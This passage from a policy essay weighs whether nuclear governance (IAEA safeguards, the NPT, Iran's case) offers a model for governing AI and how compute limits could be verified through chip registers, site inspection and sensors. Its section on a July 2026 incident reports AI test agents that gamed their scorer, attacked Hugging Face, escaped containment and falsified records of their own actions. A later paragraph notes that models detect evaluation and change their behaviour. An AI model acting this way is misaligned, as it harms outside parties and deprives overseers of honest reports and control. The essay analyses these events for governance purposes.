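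Enforcement has been slow and divided. The Board waited until September 2026 to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the report was mandatory and that the Board had postponed it to give Iran more time. The Board's resolution to report Iran passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Council action, which makes concrete measures unlikely, according to Gulf Daily News' *IAEA reports Tehran to UN Security Council*. Six older Council resolutions ordering Iran to stop enrichment had come back into force a year earlier, but Iran disputes their legitimacy and inspectors cannot check whether it complies.

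The agency's limited legal authority was also a problem, though a smaller one. Without the Additional Protocol, it had less access to undeclared sites. But Iran has also refused the access that its basic agreement requires, and giving the agency more legal rights would not have changed that.

### Different rules for different states

The five recognised nuclear states are inspected under different rules from other countries. Under voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA, each chooses which civilian plants to make available, and the agency selects some of those to inspect. These states may also withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the agency inspects only particular items there, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

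Other members accepted this inequality partly because the five promised to disarm. Stockpiles have fallen sharply since the Cold War, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five has given up its weapons. The duty to accept safeguards also has an exception that favors stronger states. A non-nuclear state may take uranium out of safeguards to power a military submarine if it agrees on arrangements with the IAEA and does not use the uranium in a bomb.

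Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, that had never happened before. The United States insisted on a passage that criticised Iran. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that Iran rejected the passage and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

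That dispute may have hidden a wider one over disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear states for resisting serious disarmament talks. According to Inter Press Service, negotiators had weakened much of the wording on those states' obligations by the last draft, but the conference still failed.

A failed conference doesn't change any state's legal duties, and inspections continue as before. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but follow through weakly. The danger builds gradually, because states without weapons have less reason to accept stricter inspections, such as those under the Additional Protocol, if they conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states will never keep their side of the bargain.

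### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

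The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's success. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so his figures were more a warning than a neutral forecast. The treaty's record among its members also partly reflects who joined. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option of building a bomb and stayed out, while many members had never had the means or the wish to build one.

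Alliances explain much of the restraint among states that could have built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which gave them less reason to build their own. South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons in secret but stopped under pressure from the United States, on which their defence depended. Inspectors could not have applied that pressure, but the treaty helped the United States apply it, because the United States could ask its allies to keep a promise they had made to other countries too.

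Argentina and Brazil are better evidence for inspection. They were rivals with unsafeguarded enrichment or reprocessing work, and neither depended on American nuclear protection as South Korea did. Around 1990 they renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, several years before either joined the NPT. But their new civilian governments had already begun to trust each other and wanted to end the rivalry, and inspection made it easier to do so.

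The wish to deter attack can also lead a state to seek nuclear weapons, and an inspection agency cannot make a frightened state feel safe from its enemies. North Korea has the bomb and has not been invaded, while foreign powers have attacked Iraq and Iran. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

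Nobody can precisely divide the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the same states often had an ally, a treaty obligation and inspectors. Alliances probably did more to restrain states with a powerful enemy nearby. The treaty and the IAEA probably did more to restrain the many states that would want a bomb only if a neighbour were building one, since regular inspections gave them some assurance that it was not. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the inspectors deserve little credit for that because they do not oversee the nuclear powers' arsenals.

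### Whether inspectors can prevent a war

Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* presents the Iranian crisis as evidence that an inspection agency is not enough to prevent conflict. Brundage argues that the IAEA has access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. Inspectors can establish that a state has broken the rules, but not what other states should do about it.

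The timing supports Brundage's view. The Board found Iran in non-compliance one day before Israel attacked, so the formal process of asking Iran to comply had barely started. The finding came too late to have caused an operation of that size, although it may have helped to justify the attack.

Iraq in 2003 supports the conclusion even more strongly, because war followed even though the IAEA had not reported a violation. In early March its head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and searches after the invasion found no such programme.

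Brundage overstates how settled the facts about Iran were. He acknowledges a "last mile" problem: the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can hardly observe. But the agency also had open questions about undeclared material and had said it could not rule out diversion. It could establish how much uranium Iran had declared, but not whether that was all of it, and the second question mattered more to a government considering an attack.

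War can also make inspectors' earlier findings unreliable. Before June 2025, the agency could say fairly precisely how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. The attacks that month damaged the enrichment plants but also ended the inspections, and Iran has kept inspectors away from the uranium ever since.

Brundage's conclusion is about an agency working alone, and he thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 agreement had survived. That agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would have left time to negotiate after a violation. While it was in full effect, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left for reasons the inspectors could do nothing about. Nobody can know whether the agreement would have prevented the later wars, but it gave Iran something to lose by cheating and its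 opponents a reason to wait, which the IAEA could not have done by itself.

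## What the comparison with nuclear technology can and cannot show

Not everyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons wants an agency with inspectors. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over dozens of others. The same history can support a race as easily as an IAEA for AI, so the conclusion people draw from it depends largely on what they are trying to do with it.

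### Four uses of the analogy

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the NPT, the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. It describes nuclear rules that states have agreed on, verified and enforced. North Korea's bomb suggests that the paper overstates how well those rules have been enforced.

Others borrow only concepts from nuclear strategy. Under mutual assured destruction, neither Cold War superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. This idea relies on threats and has little to do with cooperative governance.

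Nuclear history can also serve as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He concludes that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because the key ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for that research.

The nuclear comparison can still show that governments have considered radical options before. The State Department published a plan for international ownership of the nuclear industry, so international control of computing power is at least a respectable proposal.

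Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found all four uses when she reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She kept only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. The 43 works fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

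The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic about the nuclear comparison. One borrows from nuclear safety regulation the principle that developers must show that their work keeps certain risks below preset thresholds. The works on international institutions discuss the IAEA more than any other nuclear model, and most stress its limits.

Hatz concludes that nuclear technology and AI need to be closely similar only when the comparison is used as a template. Its other uses require a little similarity, and even a difference can be useful if it shows that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

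This distinction is helpful, but the other uses of the analogy need more similarity between AI and nuclear technology than it might suggest. Ord's warning applies only if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones did. Mutual assured destruction depended on each side being able to hit back and knowing whom to hit, but a state whose data centre fails may not know who sabotaged it. A review of works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly cover researchers who think it has lessons to offer, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their lessons are right.

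### The two technologies compared

A difference between AI and nuclear technology might be a reason not to copy the IAEA, not to expect states to agree as they did on the NPT, or not to cooperate at all. These are different conclusions, but critics of the analogy often move from one to another.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | What the difference counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Catastrophic and sudden | Possibly catastrophic, by many routes, some of them gradual | Expecting agreement |
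| Dual use | Power and bombs share materials, but bombs need special ones | The same model can do good or harm | Copying the IAEA |
| Who controls it | Governments built the weapons and own them | Private companies build nearly all the leading systems | Copying the IAEA |
| Agreement about the danger | Nobody doubted the bomb's power after 1945 | Experts disagree about the worst risks | Expecting agreement |
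| Speed of change | A decades-old bomb is still a serious threat | Leading systems soon become outdated and widely available | Copying the IAEA |
| Military and economic value | Huge military value, but under a tenth of the world's energy | Useful to armies and to almost every industry | Expecting states to give it up |
| Acting against its makers | Accidents only | Systems can work around the limits their makers set | Copying the IAEA |

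Dual use is the hardest problem for inspectors. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and Klyman and Piliero see no peaceful purpose in either process. They overstate the case, since France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for power stations, but inspectors can still use the distinction to decide which plants to watch. A general-purpose AI model has no separate dangerous mode, and one that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Inspectors checking whether a model had been "diverted" from peaceful use would therefore often have nothing to measure.

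Private control of AI is a weaker objection to the nuclear analogy. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. But state control of nuclear technology was partly a choice. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, recounts that the US government kept the technology almost entirely to itself in the 1940s and relaxed its control in the 1950s. Private firms have since run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects. An AI agency would need rules that reach companies through their governments, which would mean changing the IAEA's design, but the IAEA could still serve as a model.

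The nuclear comparison is weaker for what companies do with their AI systems. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company who decides to release a model with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She also cites the point that nuclear history has no counterpart to releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference and calls for governance at "software speed". The IAEA never worked that fast. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A body that took as long to extend its rules to frontier AI would be inspecting obsolete systems.

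The NPT let states renounce nuclear weapons and keep their power stations, so most members gave up little by joining. With AI, the dangerous system and the profitable one may be the same, which makes it harder to expect states to renounce it. They could still agree on how to test it or what not to use it for.

### A system that acts against its makers

A reactor can melt down and a warhead can go off by accident, but unlike some current AI systems, neither pursues a goal. In July 2026, a large number of AI systems pursued a goal that their developer had not given them.

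On 8 July OpenAI began a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and they wanted to trick the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead.

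The agents coordinated against limits that their developer had set, but it would be a stretch to call this a rebellion, since they were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. Models from two other companies, Meta and Anthropic, also escaped controlled environments, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment.

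The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no attempt to fool people. Still, while nuclear safeguards are designed for the possibility that a human operator has tampered with the records, an AI inspectorate would also have to consider that the AI system had tampered with them without the operator's knowledge.

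This difference makes the IAEA harder to copy, but it strengthens the case for cooperation, because no government gains when its own system escapes. The nearest nuclear parallel is unauthorised use of a weapon, which the superpowers helped each other prevent. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which lock a weapon until someone enters a code. Jeffrey Ding, whose research Hatz summarises, found that rivals share complex safety technology less easily, because sharing it requires them to trust each other with sensitive information. Rivals may therefore agree on simple safety measures well before they agree on limits.

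### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

Ian Stewart's main objection, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), is that states act together only after they agree a danger is real, and that nobody has yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Critics often shorten this argument to the remark that AI has had no Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, similarly contrast the hypothetical dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons, which they say were known and quantifiable from early on. They also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does to minorities and people in poorer countries.

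Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new model will produce evidence on the remaining questions. He accepts that scientists have no consensus on future systems. The agreement he describes is real but narrow. It could support shared tests or incident reports, but a strict limit on capability would probably require a much stronger shared belief, that superintelligence might kill everyone.

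Stewart's condition is also stricter than what nuclear cooperation required. States needed to agree that the bomb was terrible, but they created the IAEA and the NPT without a proven path to human extinction. Hiroshima had shown that one bomb could destroy a city. Scientists did not seriously study whether smoke from a nuclear war could wreck the world's climate until the 1980s, when both the agency and the treaty already existed. States also joined the IAEA partly because they wanted reactors.

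The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the objection that loss of control is speculation, which was a fair one in 2023. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the break-in the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and executed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, says in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that no human was in the loop and that the harm was real.

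But the harm was small. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that the agents stole no customer data. At Hiroshima, a government deliberately used a weapon that worked as intended, whereas in July a system did something nobody had ordered. So AI has still had no Hiroshima, but its loss-of-control risks are no longer purely hypothetical.

Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, may be a better comparison. It alarmed the public without killing anyone. Kahn and Forlini report that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." The 1979 accident mostly changed regulation within the United States. The binding international conventions on nuclear safety came after the far worse Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

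In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 to work out which crises lead to lasting rules. They find that a crisis is most likely to do so if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, the relevant experts have established authority, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. The financial crisis met these conditions and produced new banking rules. The pandemic killed millions, but governments argued about its origin and blamed each other, and it led to few lasting international rules or institutions.

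July's break-in meets few of these standards. Cybersecurity experts have authority, but the damage was limited to one American company, and no international body had the power to respond. The cause was also open to dispute, since one security researcher suspected it was simply a failure of control in OpenAI's lab.

The break-in also gave people a reason to compete harder. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack, because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, concluded that the United States should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, responded to the same break-in by calling for mandatory testing and international cooperation.

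In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) fears that even a disaster on that scale would not unite people enough, because companies compete for profit while the United States and China compete for power. The events of 1946 support him, since a plan for international control of nuclear technology failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. The absence of a comparable AI disaster may help explain why states have not agreed, but such a disaster would do little to guarantee agreement.

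### Objections from the technology

Afina and Lewis also object that nuclear weapons need rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is essentially software. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* attributes a similar point to Stewart's article. Belfield answers that although the finished model is intangible, training it takes expensive equipment and a lot of power. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could use five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

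The reply holds until training ends. After that, Afina and Lewis are right, because an inspector who finds a data centre still cannot find every copy of the trained model. Belfield also acknowledges that his case depends on whether computing power continues to drive progress. If better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with far fewer chips, his proposals become much less useful.

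AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also argues that the nuclear system is in effect an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something nobody else can get. In AI, advanced chips come closest to this, but smugglers have taken them to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. Both can be right, because the chip supply chain may be very concentrated now and much less so in ten years. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on a permanent cartel than against using the time the present one provides.

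The most original objection in AI Frontiers is that nuclear weapons have binary value. A state either has the bomb or does not, and even an old bomb transforms its position. The value of AI depends on how good it is, so there is no single threshold for a treaty to enforce. The article's own example of the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites complicates this argument, because progress short of a bomb mattered there. Iran had no bomb, and its enemies were reacting to how close they thought it had come.

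The article also concedes that superintelligence might have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, which is the case Bostrom's argument addresses. The objection is therefore strong against an NPT for ordinary AI but much weaker against one for superintelligence. Negotiators would still have to define the threshold for superintelligence before anyone crossed it.

Another critic, Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, argued that the IAEA model had "already failed". Belfield responds that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. The cases of Iraq, North Korea and Iran suggest that it has been less successful at finding hidden sites and at enforcement, but they don't show that the world would have been safer without inspectors.

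### "Nuclear weapons were controlled, so AI can be"

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, make a hopeful appeal to the past. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once ran the agency that inspects chemical weapons. The summary of their article says that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. As a call to action this is fine. As an argument that AI can be controlled, the nuclear example needs several more premises:

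1. The world really did control nuclear weapons.
2. It did so through agreements and institutions, and not mainly through luck, fear or expense.
3. Whatever made those institutions work is also present in the case of AI.
4. The same degree of control would be enough for AI.
5. There is enough time to build it.

The premise about control is true only in a limited sense, because the NPT mainly kept more countries from getting the bomb. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in work that Hatz summarises, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. The superpowers could agree because other countries made most of the sacrifice. A limit on superintelligence would require the leaders to restrain themselves, which is closer to what the 1946 plan required.

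Alliances also deserve some of the credit given to institutions in the nuclear case. Like nuclear technology, AI has a small number of leading developers and a physical bottleneck, at least for now. But it has no clear military threshold, and there is no settled view of how dangerous it is.

The weakest premise seems to be that the same degree of control would be enough for AI. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers because each government expects retaliation and wants to live. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a system that let nine states build superintelligence would have failed. The nuclear standard might be enough for less extreme dangers, such as cyberattacks, because the world could survive a few failures.

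Time is also short. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first bomb, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that. Nobody knows how long there will be to set up an international body for AI, but the systems that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable than anything available three years earlier, when Altman proposed an IAEA for superintelligence.

The nuclear comparison shows only that states that deeply distrusted each other have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology and let foreigners check their compliance. This refutes the claim that rivals never do such things. But we cannot infer how likely they are to do so again, because this is one history and nobody can rerun it.

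### "AI is not like uranium, so no agency can work"

The opposite argument also depends on the unstated premise that an agency can work only on something like uranium. Of the six functions an international body might have, inspection and restriction depend most on finding and counting things. A scientific panel can assess risks, and a standards body can define an AI incident, without tracking any material. International bodies already oversee banks and airlines, whose risks come largely from how people behave.

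Inspection can fail even for uranium, which is physical, measurable and hard to produce. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme and no longer know where Iran's most enriched stock is. The IAEA therefore fails if the standard is catching every violation. An AI agency might meet a lower standard, making violations harder and more likely to come to light, with much less than perfect knowledge.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. Once people have copied a model's weights, no agency can count the copies or get them back, so a body that promised to stop the spread of existing models would fail. But states can still limit how they use a technology they cannot contain. In Klyman and Piliero's example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do it.

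LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would help international inspection, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't give inspectors a reliable declaration. But a government may hesitate to slow its companies down unless it can also see what its rivals are doing, so governments need to work on domestic and international rules at the same time.

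## Whether limits on AI development could be verified

Most detailed proposals for verifying limits on AI development concentrate on chips and large data centres, because compute is easier to inspect than the other main inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone who has the data or algorithms can copy them quickly and store them almost anywhere. Large data centres cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a small city, and their chips come from a handful of suppliers.

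*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early argument that limits on AI could be verified, reviewed how states had verified three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did. Baker concluded that, with a lot of preparation, checking large-scale AI training could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Someone would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a modest inspection system early so that they could strengthen it when they had the political will.

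Nuclear verification has a clean record partly because states have seldom challenged the strongest verification systems. Baker notes that Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons while it applied both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Inspectors learned of undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence agencies, and an AI inspectorate would probably need the same help to find a hidden data centre.

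### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

| Property | Uranium and plutonium for bombs | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Production takes enrichment plants or reactors, which few states have | Few companies can make them, but the world's supply is growing very fast |
| Traceability | Operators must weigh and sample powders, liquids and metal, with some error | Each chip is a separate object that can carry its own identifier |
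| Detectability | Radiation and stray particles can give away even small amounts | A chip leaves no such trace, but a large data centre needs visible cooling and a lot of power |
| Civilian demand | Most power stations use uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb | Ordinary businesses use the same chips as frontier developers |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it |

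The clearest advantage of chips over nuclear material is that they can be counted exactly. A plant that handles plutonium may be several kilograms short on paper because nobody can measure the material perfectly, whereas a data centre that lists 10,000 chips and has 9,999 is missing one.

Chips are also scarce for now. The research group Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have few owners to deal with. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, the American market leader. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about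 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Scarcity is a weaker safeguard for AI computing power than for plutonium, because the supply of computing power is growing so quickly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI thinks most of this capacity probably does not go to frontier developers. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would therefore mostly find computers being used for other work.

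Larger data centres are easier to detect. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, without anyone's permission. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the servers could use. They inferred which chips filled the buildings from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour indicated which buildings were running.

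They estimated that Horinger had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026, puts the Tennessee site's capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

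This is impressive for outsiders working from photographs, but it would not be precise enough to enforce a limit. The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so nobody could tell whether the site exceeded a cap of 100,000. The site was also built openly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and that the first building was operating 20 months later. Other governments would have plenty of warning of such a site, but the images could not show what the chips were computing.

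Horinger is small compared with Colossus 2, but it is far larger than a developer would need to reach the thresholds in current law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Horinger's top speed is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, at the low precision that AI chips handle fastest. At 40% of that speed, it would reach the threshold in about 43 hours. A developer that could train for 90 days would need only about 1,600 H100s, a fiftieth of the site's capacity.

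### Registering chips and inspecting sites

A register of chips would start at the factory. In Baker's design, every advanced chip carries a unique identifier, and states report where it is. Inspectors check production figures by monitoring the chip-making machines, the factory's purchases of materials and everything that leaves the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes requiring sellers to check who their customers are, as banks must.

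The register would not include chips that smugglers had already moved. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. If each chip cost $30,000, the network smuggled more than 5,000, about three times as many as the 90-day training run would need.

This problem shrinks over time. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips in use today would provide less than a tenth of it in two years. Unregistered chips would still work, but they would become less useful for competing at the frontier. This is a good reason to start a register before states agree on any limit.

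Owners would then declare which chips they keep at each site. Inspectors could choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. If N is the number of registered chips, M the number that are missing or altered, and p the chance of finding at least one of them, then Baker's formula for the number of chips to check is:

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 1,600 of them. Inspectors who checked about 1,440 chips would have a 90% chance of noticing that some were missing. That is manageable, since IAEA inspectors check about 25,000 seals a year.

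Random checks can show that declared chips are missing, but they will not reveal undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors would compare each building with its declared design and monitor what goes in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as feasible in under two years, because most sites already have fences and cameras. An undeclared data centre is much harder to find. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, records of equipment purchases, informants and intelligence agencies.

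States and companies would fear that inspectors might steal their secrets. The United States and Russia addressed a similar fear in New START, their 2010 nuclear treaty, by letting inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors who only had to read a chip's identifier could likewise do so without seeing any model or data.

### Checking what the chips are used for

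Inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they want a system that could catch even a state determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that an operator's declarations are accurate and that it is not doing other work in secret.

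Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what each chip has run.
- Devices on the cables between chips could capture the data passing through and compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a site has done, while separate computers that both sides trust repeat parts of the declared work.

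The approach with sensors resembles nuclear material accounting. The operator declares a training run and provides confidential records of it. The trusted computers rerun parts of it, and if they get the same results, the declaration is probably true. Inspectors then compare the declared computing with the total estimated from the sensors to identify any computing the operator has not explained.

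Estimating a site's computing power, like nuclear accounting, is least reliable at the largest sites. If inspectors could estimate a site's total to within 5%, the margin at Colossus 2 would be about 74,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of Horinger. The 5% is only an illustration, but the estimate would have to be extremely precise to rule out a secret run at a site that big. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a site with a mixture of older and newer chips is harder to judge.

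Records kept inside the chips could leave a smaller margin of error, but inspectors would have to trust the chips, and a government may doubt the security features on a chip its rival designed. Devices outside the chips partly avoid this problem because both sides can examine them, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centres.

None of this equipment is ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and contests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. Their findings support Baker's cautious optimism of 2023, but much of the preparation still has to be done.

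*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off certain chips if the treaty's technical body cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that they stay off. Confirming that a data centre is idle is far easier than confirming that its work is harmless. But the owners would lose all the legitimate uses of those chips, so states would probably accept this rule only if they already considered superintelligence an emergency.

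Inspection equipment might also leak secrets or, if it can shut chips down, give whoever controls it power over a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Requiring joint approval would make the system more cooperative, but it could also let a violator's allies delay a response.

### Testing models and listening to staff

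An agreement might require developers to test a model before releasing it, for instance to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Independent testers would need access to the model and proof that the developer later released the same one. Providing that proof without revealing the model is another unsolved problem in the programme that Baker and colleagues set out.

Even a tester with full access could draw the wrong conclusion. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better prompt or better tools might bring it out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Nuclear inspectors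 do not have this problem, because the properties of uranium are the same whether or not it is being inspected.

Test results also apply only to the version tested. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That takes too little computing for data-centre inspectors to notice.

People are a more promising source of information in the near term. A forbidden training run would need engineers, managers and data-centre staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence gathering by states. These methods need little new technology and can cover every part of an agreement, including hidden sites.

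Whether whistleblowers would expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal or frightened those people are. An engineer in a state that imprisons dissenters would take a great risk by reporting one, and the state might keep the secret within a small group. Whistleblowing could also become less reliable if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, because fewer people would know enough to report anything.

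### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A limit on training compute only indirectly limits what a model can do. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to reach the same performance, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models.

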